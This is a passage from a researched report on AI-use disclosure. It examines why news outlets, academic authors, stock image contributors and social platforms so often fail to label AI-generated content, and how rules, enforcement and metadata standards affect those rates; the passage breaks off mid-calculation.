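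However, the bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright. Text that AI wrote alone isn't eligible, but an article probably qualifies once a journalist has added some original writing. The exemption would therefore cover most mixed articles, which made up 43% of those Pangram flagged, and many AI drafts that an editor had substantially revised. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

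The exception also gives publishers a reason not to label an article, since a label would suggest that competitors may copy it. A publisher in doubt would be better off having someone rewrite a few paragraphs and claiming the exception. The rewrite might improve the article, but readers would not be told about the AI's role.

Critics have other objections to the bill. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that it would force news organisations to adopt the government's message, and that courts could halt publication of unlabelled material. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, thinks nobody can tell how much AI help counts as "substantial". The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets. That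 is probably true, given the audit's results, but readers of those outlets are also the most likely to be reading AI text without knowing it.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected that it covered artistic and expressive content and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). News has at least as strong a claim to those protections, so the veto is a bad sign for supporters of the pending bill.

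Broadcasters and newspaper publishers lobbied against the bill instead of offering a common labelling rule of their own, which doesn't fit the idea that companies adopt voluntary disclosure rules to prevent a law. Legislators removed the provisions that the New York State Broadcasters Association considered most onerous, according to its *NY Legislative Update*, so lobbying may have been cheaper than self-regulation.

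### Which explanation fits, and what a second audit should test

The penalty view fits the evidence best. In most experiments, readers trust stories less when they are labelled as using AI. Outsiders rarely expose unlabelled use, and few newspapers disclose it. Copying among peers helps to explain why large publishers' codes look alike, but most local newspapers still have no public code.

Reputation does seem to matter, though not in the way the reward view predicts. Newspapers with the most valuable names mostly protect them by keeping AI out of their news pages. The FT labels the AI features it does offer readers, such as chatbots and summaries, but many readers would recognise these as automated anyway. Concern for trust therefore leads papers to use less AI, and to disclose it where hiding it would gain them little. It has much less effect on a local paper with few staff, which may badly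 need the money AI saves.

A repeat of the Maryland audit could test this explanation if it sampled articles differently. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy, too few to compare with the rest. A second audit should take perhaps 200 flagged articles from newspapers with a disclosure rule and 200 from similar newspapers without one, and record whether each rule covered the kind of AI use that the detector found. If codes shape habits, the first group should disclose far more often, and newspapers with older codes should disclose most often. If both groups disclose equally rarely, the codes are not changing what newsrooms do.

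The audit should also repeat the original sample to measure change over time. With another 200 articles, it would need to find about 18 disclosures (9%) to show with confidence that the rate had risen from 3.5%. A fall in the share of flagged articles would need separate checking, because the detector may miss more text from newer models.

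## Academic publishing: why most journals require disclosure and few authors give it

Most of the newspapers in the Maryland audit had no public rule on AI, so the audit couldn't show whether rules work. Academic journals are a better test because most leading ones require authors to disclose AI use, and every paper goes through an editor who could ask about it. Yet hardly any published papers contain a disclosure.

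### How the rule spread

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which both advise journal editors, set the pattern in 2023 when they ruled that AI can't be an author and that authors must declare their use of it. According to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), COPE ruled out AI authorship because an AI tool can't take responsibility for the work. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, three of the largest publishers, also changed their instructions to authors.

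A large publisher can set AI policy for many journals at once. In a panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an editor explained that *Statistics in Medicine* follows the policy of its publisher, Wiley. The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI rule for authors at the time. Journals with lower citation rankings are also less likely to have guidelines, as *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing* (2025) found in medicine.

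The content of the rules also suggests that journals copied them. Of the 100 journals in *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 97 do not accept AI as an author and 96 require disclosure at submission, the two points on which ICMJE and COPE had agreed. But 37 allow AI-generated images, 39 forbid them and 24 have no stated rule. If the editors had each thought the matter through, they would probably have disagreed more about authorship and disclosure too.

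### Rules in most journals, disclosures in few papers

Peking University researchers He and Bu examined 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no rule, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure, raising the share from 70% to about 85%.

They also estimated the amount of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers, using the word-frequency method that works on whole groups of texts. AI text increased after ChatGPT's release, equally fast in journals with and without a policy. This held within each broad field, and three other detection methods gave similar trends. Bu told The Scientist that researchers were "voting with their keyboards", as Bradford reported in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*.

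That result is weak evidence about whether disclosure rules work, though, because nearly 97% of the policies allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. If every author obeyed such a policy, disclosures would increase, but AI text could still grow as fast as before.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. If the papers were spread evenly over the period, at roughly 8,000 per quarter, the number of disclosures rose from about one in the first quarter to about 36 in the last.

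He and Bu caution that they don't know when each journal introduced its policy. Papers often take many months to appear, so authors may have submitted some of them before the rule existed, and the policies' full effect may not show yet. This is a fair caution about journals that acted late, but a weaker one about those that adopted a rule in 2023, because most of their papers from early 2025 were probably submitted after the rule.

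### Testing the 40-to-1 gap

He and Bu's best-known figure is a ratio of about 40 to 1 between AI use and disclosure in the first quarter of 2025. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported it as meaning that one in 40 papers suspected of AI use admits it, and He and Bu describe it in much the same way. Their calculation doesn't quite support that. They divided the estimated AI share of the text by the share of papers with a disclosure. Since 0.43% of papers had one, the AI share must have been about 17%:

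17 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 40.

But 17% is a share of the text, and the share of papers that used AI could be higher. The ratio is right if AI wrote the whole abstract in 17 of every 100 papers and nothing in the rest. If it wrote half the abstract in each paper that used it, then 34 of every 100 papers used AI and the ratio is about 80 to 1.

The number of disclosures is also uncertain, and probably too low. The 76 disclosures came from methods and acknowledgments sections, but He and Bu found that the second most common place journals want the statement is a section just before the references. Searches in single fields have found higher rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 papers (2.5%). The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB, 2025) describes a study of nearly 2,000 radiology papers that found a rate of 1.7%.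 If the disclosure rate were 2.5%, He and Bu's ratio would be about 7 to 1.

It is better to check the same papers for both AI text and disclosure. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this for 7,251 articles published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. A commercial detector classed 195 as containing more than 10% AI text. Six of those (3.1%) disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing.

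Some of the 195 flagged articles were probably human-written, because the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before AI writing tools became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles throughout, about 70 of the flags were errors and the disclosure rate was closer to 5%. Other flagged articles may have appeared before August 2023, when the journal began to require disclosure. The detector also flagged only six of the 15 articles that disclosed AI help, so it seems to miss a lot of light use. These misses don't bias the 3.1% disclosure rate as long as the detector misses disclosed and undisclosed use equally often.

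NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) also counts papers rather than text. Richard She of NTU found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers he analysed. That is about 29 times He and Bu's 0.43% and 5 times the 2.5% from medical education. The gap could therefore be much smaller than 40 to 1, but even at 5 to 1, four in five papers with AI text don't disclose it.

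### Whether a direct question gets more answers

Authors can forget to write a disclosure statement, or not know that the journal requires one. Some publishers instead put a mandatory disclosure question on the submission form. The JAMA Network journals began requiring disclosure in August 2023, and BMJ Group introduced compulsory questions in April 2024.

Authors disclose more often when asked. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that authors declared AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network journals. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), found a rate of 5.7% at BMJ journals. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Authors and Reviewers*, by Sarachaga and Steffens, counted 70 declarations among 961 authors at *Eurosurveillance*,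 an infectious disease journal. Only 13 of the 70 gave the tool's version, which the journal requires.

| Papers | Where the disclosure appeared | Share of all papers with one |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 papers in many fields | Published paper | 0.1% |
| 7,251 in *JAMA Network Open* | Published paper | 0.2% |
| Nearly 2,000 in radiology | Published paper | 1.7% |
| 2,046 in medical education | Published paper | 2.5% |
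| Over 105,000 sent to 13 JAMA Network journals | Submission form | 3.3% |
| 25,114 sent to 49 BMJ Group journals | Submission form | 5.7% |
| 961 sent to *Eurosurveillance* | Submission system | 7% |

These rows cover different fields and years, so the most useful comparison is within *JAMA Network Open*, which has figures of both kinds. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that 4.1% of submissions to the journal between September 2023 and May 2025 declared AI use. Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 15 of the 7,251 published articles.

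Part of that difference arises because Wolfrath and colleagues included articles from before the rule and ignored uses other than writing. But even if all 15 disclosures were in the half of the articles that appeared after August 2023, the rate would be only about 0.4%, a tenth of the rate on the submission form. Manuscripts with declared AI use were also less likely to reach review, which explains some of the remaining gap, but surely not all of it. Some authors probably disclose AI use to the editor but not to readers.

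Whether 5.7% is low depends on how many authors used AI. AlFayyad and colleagues compare it with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they had used AI. Those surveys exaggerate the gap, since someone who used AI for one paper out of ten still counts as a user. AI detectors give a better comparison, and Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran one on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It found AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024 but in only 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT, so false positives explain little of the 2024 figure.

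If authors submitted AI text to BMJ Group's journals as often as to the AACR's, about a quarter of those who submitted it disclosed it. The estimate is rough because the journals differ and some authors declared uses that a detector can't identify, such as data analysis, but it is still several times the 3% to 5% in *JAMA Network Open*'s published articles.

The AACR's own disclosure rate is harder to interpret. Alves (2025), reporting from a conference in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years*, writes that fewer than 25% of AACR authors disclosed AI use, but he doesn't say whether he means all authors or only those with flagged text. He presents the figure as a shortfall, which makes sense only if he means authors with flagged text. If so, the figure agrees with the estimate for BMJ Group.

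Asking authors directly therefore seems to increase disclosure, but most who use AI still answer no. The preprint of the BMJ study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, concludes that compulsory questions "may have only limited value" and that journals need ways to detect undisclosed use. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA study, told MedPage Today that editors "simply have to trust authors to be honest".

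### Why authors say nothing

Most explanations for why authors don't disclose AI use come from editors and researchers who study disclosure, not from the authors themselves, so they are partly guesswork. One explanation is that authors don't know which uses they must disclose. Matsubara (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling. An author who asks ChatGPT to improve the English in a paragraph has arguably used it for both.

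Authors may also disagree with the rule. The computer scientists surveyed for *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* thought disclosure more necessary when AI helped design or analyse a study than when it helped with the writing, and less necessary the more a human was involved. Language correction made up 68% of the uses that JAMA Network authors declared. If undisclosed use is similar, most of it is the kind that researchers think least needs disclosing.

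Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, compared hiding AI use to hiding a conflict of interest and told Bradford, "I would describe it as a lie". He wants publishers to drop vague exemptions for "light editing". *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) instead proposes matching the disclosure to the risk, because a yes-or-no statement doesn't distinguish proofreading from drafting.

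Glynn's rule would be easier to follow, and answering yes would no longer count against anyone if nearly everyone had to do it. But editors would learn almost nothing from a yes unless the form asked what the AI had done. A short list of tasks to tick would probably meet both concerns. It would also fix a problem at BMJ Group, where 31% of those who disclosed AI use didn't name the tool.

Some authors don't know the rule. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* interviewed editors of health education journals, who often found that disclosures lacked basic details or were in the wrong place. One editor, whose journal suggests disclosing AI use in the methods section, couldn't recall ever seeing a disclosure there. But not knowing the rule can't explain a false answer on a form that asks directly about AI use.

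Authors may not disclose AI use because they fear how reviewers will react. Matsubara points out that journals rarely tell authors how a disclosure will affect the decision. Authors may therefore expect a lower score for the same paper. At a journal that never runs a detector, the chance of exposure is close to zero. If authors disclose only when the chance of exposure times its harm (p × E) exceeds the harm they expect from disclosing (D), even a slight fear is then enough to keep them quiet. Game developers on Steam answer a similar question and disclose far more often, perhaps partly because no reviewer judges whether their work deserves to appear.

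Some evidence supports authors' fear that disclosure will lead to rejection, but it is weaker than it looks. AACR editors were much more likely to reject a paper before review if AI text was detected in it, wherever its authors came from. Evanko and Di Natale measured AI text, not statements about it, so the editors may have been reacting to poor papers rather than showing the bias against "stated AI usage" that Alves inferred. The JAMA data do concern declared use, and manuscripts with a declaration fared worse there too, but weaker papers may be more likely to involve AI. A journal could separate the effect of disclosure from that of quality by hiding the declaration from a random half of its editors and comparing the two groups' decisions.

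A survey of Chinese medical researchers suggests that few object to disclosure in principle. *Artificial Intelligence Use and Acknowledgment in Medical Research Writing Among Chinese Scholars*, by Zhang, Duan and colleagues, reports responses from 159 reviewers for the *Chinese Medical Journal*. Of these, 93 had used AI in writing papers, mostly to translate or polish them after drafting. Only 29% (apparently 27 of the 93 users) had declared it in past submissions. But only 17% of all respondents thought papers shouldn't acknowledge AI use, and 62% wanted a separate section for the acknowledgment.

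### Sanctions arrive in 2026

Until recently, authors who hid AI use risked very little. The NeurIPS conference's position paper track changed that in 2026 by treating a missing or false declaration as evidence against the author. It normally rejected a paper if its AI detector flagged at least 90% of the text, or 80% if the authors had other suspicious submissions. The threshold was only 50% for authors who had declared no AI use or made no declaration. That lower threshold accounted for 22 of the 178 rejections. The organisers asked for proof, such as a version history, that humans had developed the content of another 123 papers.

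NeurIPS hasn't published a disclosure rate, but its figures imply one. The detector flagged at least half the text in 62.3% of the 969 submissions, or about 604 papers. Any author of such a paper who had not declared AI use should have received an outright rejection. Only 178 papers did, so the authors of the other 426 must have declared some use:

426 ÷ 604 ≈ 71%.

This assumes that the organisers applied their thresholds consistently. The figure is a minimum, because some rejected authors may also have declared AI use.

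Seventy per cent is far above anything in the medical journals. NeurIPS required a statement from every author and warned that breaches could lead to rejection. It also allowed AI copy-editing, so authors could admit to some AI use without admitting to a breach. Many probably used this to declare less than they had done. AI use is also normal among computer scientists, which may make them less afraid to mention it. We can't tell from the figure which of these mattered most, but researchers will disclose AI use under some conditions.

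The preprint server arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, instead targets unchecked AI output. Since May 2026, it has threatened authors with a one-year suspension for leaving in such errors as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. All co-authors normally share responsibility. Some suspended authors will also have to publish with a reputable journal or conference before they can post freely again, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026).

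arXiv's rule punishes careless use of AI, whether or not the author disclosed it. An author who discloses AI use but misses one invented reference risks a year's suspension, while one who checks everything can leave AI use undisclosed without that risk. The rule may reduce bad papers, but it gives nobody a reason to disclose. Research integrity experts also doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

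JAMA has moved from disclosure towards prohibition. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA's August 2026 guidance still requires authors to disclose AI use but bars them from using AI to write opinion pieces and letters to the editor. JAMA Network authors had been most likely to declare AI use in those formats, with odds more than 70% higher than for research articles. Authors who disclose that AI wrote a letter would now be admitting to breaking the rules. Declarations for letters will probably fall sharply, and without a detector the editors won't know whether AI use has fallen too.

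### Whether an unchecked rule changes conduct

Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures in He and Bu's sample appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. If those journals published about 70% of the papers, authors disclosed about as often in journals without a policy. Had policies doubled the disclosure rate, about 63 of the 76 disclosures would have appeared in journals with one, instead of about 51. A sample this small could hide a modest effect, but probably not a doubling.

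Rules for reviewers have had little lasting effect either. The AACR banned its reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Detected AI text in their comments fell at first, then rose again to 4.8% of comments in 2024. JAMA Network journals also restrict AI use in reviewing and ask each reviewer about it. Only 0.7% reported any, according to Science Editor (2025).

The growth in AI declarations may not mean that disclosure codes have made authors more open, because AI use has grown too. At the JAMA Network, declarations rose from 1.7% of manuscripts in 2023 to 6.0% in late 2025, and at BMJ Group they rose from 4.5% to 7.3% within six months. In *JAMA Network Open*, the share of articles with detected AI text averaged 2.7% over the whole period and had reached 11.3% by March 2025.

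On this evidence, a written rule that nobody checks has very little effect. This could be due to decoupling, where journals adopt a rule without enforcing it, or to authors' fear of reviewers. A large publisher could test which matters more by announcing detector checks at a randomly chosen half of its journals, then promising authors at half the journals in each group that reviewers won't see their declarations. If only the checks raised disclosure, the main problem was a lack of enforcement, and if only the promise did, it was fear of reviewers.

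## Stock imagery: how liability to customers shaped the rules

A journal rarely loses money when an author hides AI use, but a stock image library can lose money when a contributor does, because the library licenses ready-made pictures to advertisers, publishers and other businesses and promises that they are legally safe to use. In late 2022, three of the largest libraries responded differently to AI images. Getty Images banned them, Shutterstock refused them from contributors but sold its own, and Adobe Stock accepted them from contributors who labelled them as AI-generated.

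### Why a library cares where a picture came from

The library promises customers indemnification, meaning it pays if a picture it licensed infringes somebody's rights. Websites that only host users' art run much less risk, because American law generally protects them if they remove infringing work when someone complains. Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* explains that both artists and customers could bring claims against Getty because it selects and licenses its pictures.

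Suppose a library charges $10 for a picture and keeps $6.70 after paying the photographer. If a successful claim would cost it $50,000, the library loses money on average once more than about one licence in 7,500 leads to a claim:

6.70 ÷ 50,000 = 0.013%.

With a photograph, the library can find out who took it and ask for signed permission from the people in it. With an AI image, neither the library nor the contributor can easily tell whether the model has reproduced part of someone else's work, so they can't judge how great the risk is.

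In its September 2022 statement, Getty gave this uncertainty as the reason for its ban, citing "open questions" about copyright in the models' output and "unaddressed rights issues" with their training images, according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*. Chief executive Craig Peters said the ban would also protect customers' finances and reputations. But Getty couldn't reliably detect AI images, so it asked users to report them while it worked on filters. Engadget's *Getty Images bans AI-generated art over copyright concerns* noted that AI images were still easy to find on the site.

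A year later, Getty told contributors that the ban included the new generative tools in Adobe's software. PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* took this to apply to real photographs extended or altered with those tools. The same month, Getty launched its own image generator, trained on its own library. Peters told Fortune (2023) that, unlike its rivals, it "wasn't trained on the open internet with stolen imagery". Getty now offers legal cover starting at $50,000 for each image the generator produces, according to Getty Images' *Unlock endless possibilities for ideation & content creation*. Its objection was therefore limited to AI images of unknown origin.

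### Two other answers to the same risk

Shutterstock began removing AI images shortly before Getty announced its ban, and in October 2022 it announced a generator built with OpenAI. Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons for still refusing AI images from contributors. Contributors can't prove they own the images, and Shutterstock can't tell which model made them, so it can't ensure that the artists whose work trained the model get paid. Its own generator largely avoids the second problem because its partners trained it on pictures they licensed from Shutterstock.

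Shutterstock also adds the images that customers generate to its library for other customers to license, so buyers can find AI images on a site that doesn't let contributors upload any. In its statement of AI principles, Shutterstock (2023) promised not to sell AI content of unclear origin. It reported that more than 60% of the business customers it surveyed put guaranteed safe commercial use first when choosing an AI platform. The figure comes from a press release promoting that guarantee, but it fits the idea that legal safety is a large part of what these customers pay for.

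Adobe took on the risk the other two had refused. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images from outside models if contributors labelled them, and promised buyers its usual indemnification, according to Axios' *Adobe will sell AI-made stock images* (2022). Adobe's promise to customers was similar to Getty's, but its rule was almost the opposite, so liability alone can't determine a library's rule.

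Adobe's rule gives contributors more reason to be honest about using AI than Getty's does, because they can still earn royalties after admitting it, whereas at Getty they lose the sale.

### How Adobe's tick-box works

Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* and Adobe's *Submit generative AI content*, both updated in June 2026, set out the process:

1. The contributor checks that the AI tool's licence allows commercial sale. By submitting the image, they guarantee that they hold all the necessary rights.
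2. They keep the names of artists, real people, fictional characters and government agencies out of the prompt, title and keywords, along with references to copyrighted works. They must not imply that the image shows a real news event.
3. They tick a box marked "Created using generative AI tools".
4. If AI invented a person or property in the image, they tick a second box to declare it fictional. If the image depicts an identifiable real person, they upload that person's signed permission.
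5. Adobe reviews the image before putting it on sale and may refuse it for legal, technical or quality reasons.
6. Buyers see the AI label and can use a search filter to exclude labelled images.
7. If Adobe finds a violation, it can remove the image or close the account.

Most of these steps deal with legal claims. Even the declaration that a person is fictional serves mainly to confirm that Adobe doesn't need anyone's permission. The contributor's guarantee takes some of the risk off Adobe, but an individual artist could rarely cover a $50,000 claim, so the limits on prompts probably protect Adobe more.

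Contributors must label an image if AI added or substantially changed its main subject, but not if they only used AI to extend a background or remove a distracting passer-by. They can also use AI to remove a copyrighted design without labelling the result. That exemption makes legal sense because the edit lowers the chance of a copyright claim.

Adobe has become less strict about separating AI images from photographs. In 2022 it required contributors to file AI images as illustrations even if they looked like photographs, according to Engadget's *Adobe accepts AI-generated stock art, with limits*. Adobe now tells them to file photorealistic AI images as "Photos", so a buyer who searches for photographs will also get AI images unless they filter them out.

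### Nearly half the collection

Robert Kneschke, who blogs about stock photography, counted 313 million AI images and 342 million others on Adobe Stock in April 2025. The AI share was 48%, up from 2.5% in May 2023. Adobe disputed the percentage, but its statement in PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) contains no alternative figure.

A volunteer on Adobe's user forum also put the AI share at about 48% in October 2025, and the number of non-AI items at more than 434 million (*Images are overwhelmingly AI generated*, 2025). The two counts probably don't cover the same material, because otherwise the non-AI collection grew by 92 million in six months after taking about 20 years to reach 342 million. The later count may include video. Any count that relies on Adobe's labels may also understate the AI share, because it includes unmarked AI images among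 the human-made ones.

The label doesn't seem to have put off many buyers. In 2023 the analytics company Stock Performer found that AI images on Adobe Stock earned about four and a half times as much per image as other content, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock is Selling AI-Generated Images of the Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023). The comparison favors AI images because all of them were new, while many of the photographs were years old.

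*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) offers better evidence. It studies a large, unnamed stock image marketplace whose rules and dates match Adobe Stock's. In December 2022 the marketplace allowed labelled AI images in some categories but not others, which let Goldberg and Lam compare the two groups. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), which reports newer results from the study, estimates that allowing AI images raised total sales by 82%, while sales of non-AI images fell by 28%.

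Labels reduced clicks in the advertising experiments, where viewers saw them. A label on a stock image informs the designer who licenses it, but the designer can publish the image without telling anyone it is AI-generated. Because the designer's audience may never see the label, it gives the designer little reason to avoid the image.

### Nobody has measured how many AI images lack a label

Contributors still have a reason to leave the box unticked, because an unlabeled AI image reaches every buyer, including those who filter AI out. Their chance of being caught depends on Adobe's review. Kneschke reported that Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 500 full-time reviewers, not counting the time spent on photographs or rejected images. Adobe also uses software in its review, and in May 2025 it introduced upload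 limits.

Some AI-generated images get through without labels. The Washington Post's *These look like prizewinning photos. They’re AI fakes* (2023) reports that a search for "Gaza" on Adobe Stock returned about 13,000 results, of which more than 3,000 had AI labels. Several of the top results looked AI-generated but had no label. In *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use* (2025), documentary maker Al Yonder says he downloaded ten clips for a series that couldn't use AI and concluded that at least three were AI-generated. Even if he had chosen them at random, with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A designer quoted in PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* had the impression that the filter was "only about 50% effective".

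The closest to an official figure comes from Adobe (2024), which said it had reclassified or removed more than 100,000 items after an audit. It didn't say how many of these were unmarked AI images or how many items it had checked. Even if all of them were unmarked AI images, 100,000 is only about 0.03% of the non-AI images in Kneschke's later count, and it leaves out any that the audit missed.

No one seems to have published a rate of mislabelling, although it would be fairly easy to estimate. A researcher could run a detector on several hundred recent images that pass the filter, and on the same number uploaded before 2022 to measure the detector's false positive rate. Adobe's reviewers may produce false positives too, since an experienced forum member told Al Yonder that Adobe rejects some human-made files as AI-generated.

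### The war images, and what happened to their labels

Adobe's best-known failure involved an image it had labeled as AI-generated. In November 2023 the Australian news site Crikey reported that the first result for "Palestine" on Adobe Stock was a realistic AI image of a missile attack, titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI". A handful of small news sites, blogs and newsletters published it without saying that it was made with AI. Crikey couldn't tell whether they knew it was fake.

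The Washington Post found no sign that the image had misled large numbers of people, but a search for "Ukraine war" brought up more than 15,000 AI images. UTS, an Australian university, describes a German regional news site that published AI war images, apparently believing they were real stock photographs.

Copyright and deception are separate problems. An AI picture of a famous cartoon character can infringe copyright, while one of an invented child in a ruined city can fool people even if it infringes nothing. Adobe dealt with copyright from the start but added rules about news events only in November 2023, after journalists had reported on the war images.

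Đuđić's *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events* reports that Adobe banned titles implying that an AI image showed a newsworthy event, and required buyers who used stock images in editorial content to mark them clearly. Adobe also promised clearer labels on its site and provenance metadata in downloaded AI files. It can withdraw a licence from a buyer who deceives people, but it acknowledged that it can't control how people use the images.

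The ban on titles that name real events has a weakness, because removing the name of a war doesn't change the picture. In January 2025 PetaPixel searched Adobe Stock for "Israel Hamas", and the first result was an AI-generated explosion titled "Airstrike on the city, burning houses". That title names no real event, so it may well have complied with the ban.

A label can also disappear before anyone publishes the image. Adobe once required the words "Generative AI" in titles, dropped that requirement in 2023 when it introduced the tick-box, and now tells contributors to leave the words out. A regular buyer, replying to Hayward's *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines* (2023), complained that colleagues sent boards of selected pictures with nothing to show which were AI-generated. Readers don't normally see the file's metadata either. Peters criticised Adobe for relying on labels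 that anyone using the images can easily remove. Nobody appears to have measured how often publishers keep the labels.

### How far liability explains the rules

Some evidence suggests motives other than liability. Newgrounds, a site that hosts users' art and doesn't indemnify buyers, also banned AI images in 2022. So did the photography network PurplePort, whose chief executive said such images didn't help its community. Getty and Shutterstock might likewise have wanted to protect their contributors. Photographers seem to have needed protection, since Goldberg found that the number of active non-AI artists fell by 29% where the marketplace allowed AI. But both companies built generators that compete with their contributors, so they seem to have protected them more by paying for training data than by preserving their sales.

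Libraries may also ban outside AI images in order to sell their own. A contributor accuses Shutterstock of this in a forum thread started by RALPH_L, and the timing fits, because Shutterstock announced its generator within weeks of starting to remove AI images. The explanation fits Getty less well, since its generator came a year after its ban. Adobe has its own generator, Firefly, but still accepts images from competing tools. *Adobe's AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business* (Schonauer, 2026) cites a report that Firefly is taking customers from Adobe Stock, so owning a generator doesn't always lead a company to protect its library.

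Liability better explains which risks the libraries police. The marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied kept AI out of categories with brand names because of legal concerns but allowed it elsewhere. In 2024 Adobe added a button for reporting artists' names and possible infringement, and in February 2026 a user complained that there was still no option for reporting unlabelled AI. Adobe (2026) counted 229 intellectual-property notices about Adobe Stock from EU users in 2025, but its report has no category for missing AI labels. An unlabelled AI image that infringes nobody's rights earns Adobe money each time someone licenses it and costs the company little unless customers leave over it.

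## Social platforms: why promised labels often do not appear

Adobe relies mainly on contributors to label their AI images. Social platforms promised to ask users to declare realistic AI content, and also to detect and label it themselves. But in Indicator's October 2025 audit, five platforms correctly labelled only 169 of 516 AI-made posts.

### What the platforms promised

Google, Meta and other AI companies told the White House in 2023 that they would develop watermarks, but most promises of visible labels came in 2024. In February of that year, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said Meta would label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock as those companies added metadata to them, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

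In March YouTube began requiring creators to disclose AI content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place or event. The rule exempts animation, special effects and AI help with production (*How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*). TikTok had a similar rule for creators. In May it also promised to label some uploads automatically (*Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy*, 2024) and to attach metadata to its own AI output so that other platforms could label it (Africanews, 2024). LinkedIn said the same month that it wanted everyone to be able to identify AI images and video accurately. Pinterest promised labels too, according to Indicator.

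Meta's labeling policy grew out of a video edited without AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden that looped one moment so that he seemed to behave inappropriately with his granddaughter. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that the clip didn't break Meta's rules. It recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it, as Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) explains. If Meta leaves a post up on the basis that it will be labeled, and the label doesn't appear, users see the post without a warning.

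User declarations and automatic detection are each meant to catch AI content that the other misses, but on Instagram both could miss AI images. Early in 2026, Meta required users to label realistic AI video and audio but not images, so an AI image got a label only if its maker volunteered one or Meta's software recognised it.

### How an image gets a label automatically

Automatic labels depend heavily on cooperation between companies. Silicon Republic's *TikTok starts automatically labelling AI-generated content* (2024) reports that Microsoft, Adobe, Intel and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Meta sits on its steering committee. The coalition writes the C2PA standard, but its members decide how much to use it.

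Suppose someone makes a realistic street scene with Google's Gemini and posts it on Pinterest. IPTC (2026) describes how the companies' systems worked in March 2026, and four things had to go right:

1. Gemini writes metadata into the file. It uses a standard term for AI-generated pictures and places it inside a C2PA record. OpenAI does the same but with a different version of C2PA, while Meta puts the term in ordinary photo metadata instead. If a generator writes nothing, the platform has nothing to read.
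2. The metadata survives the upload. In 2024 IPTC complained that images often lost their metadata when people uploaded them to Facebook and other social platforms. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.
3. Pinterest's software finds the metadata and understands it. Pinterest looked for both kinds, but it couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA records, so this image would have failed here. LinkedIn would have recognised it.
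4. The platform shows a label. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the data for internal purposes and don't display it.

Small failures add up along this path. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the share of AI images that get a label is

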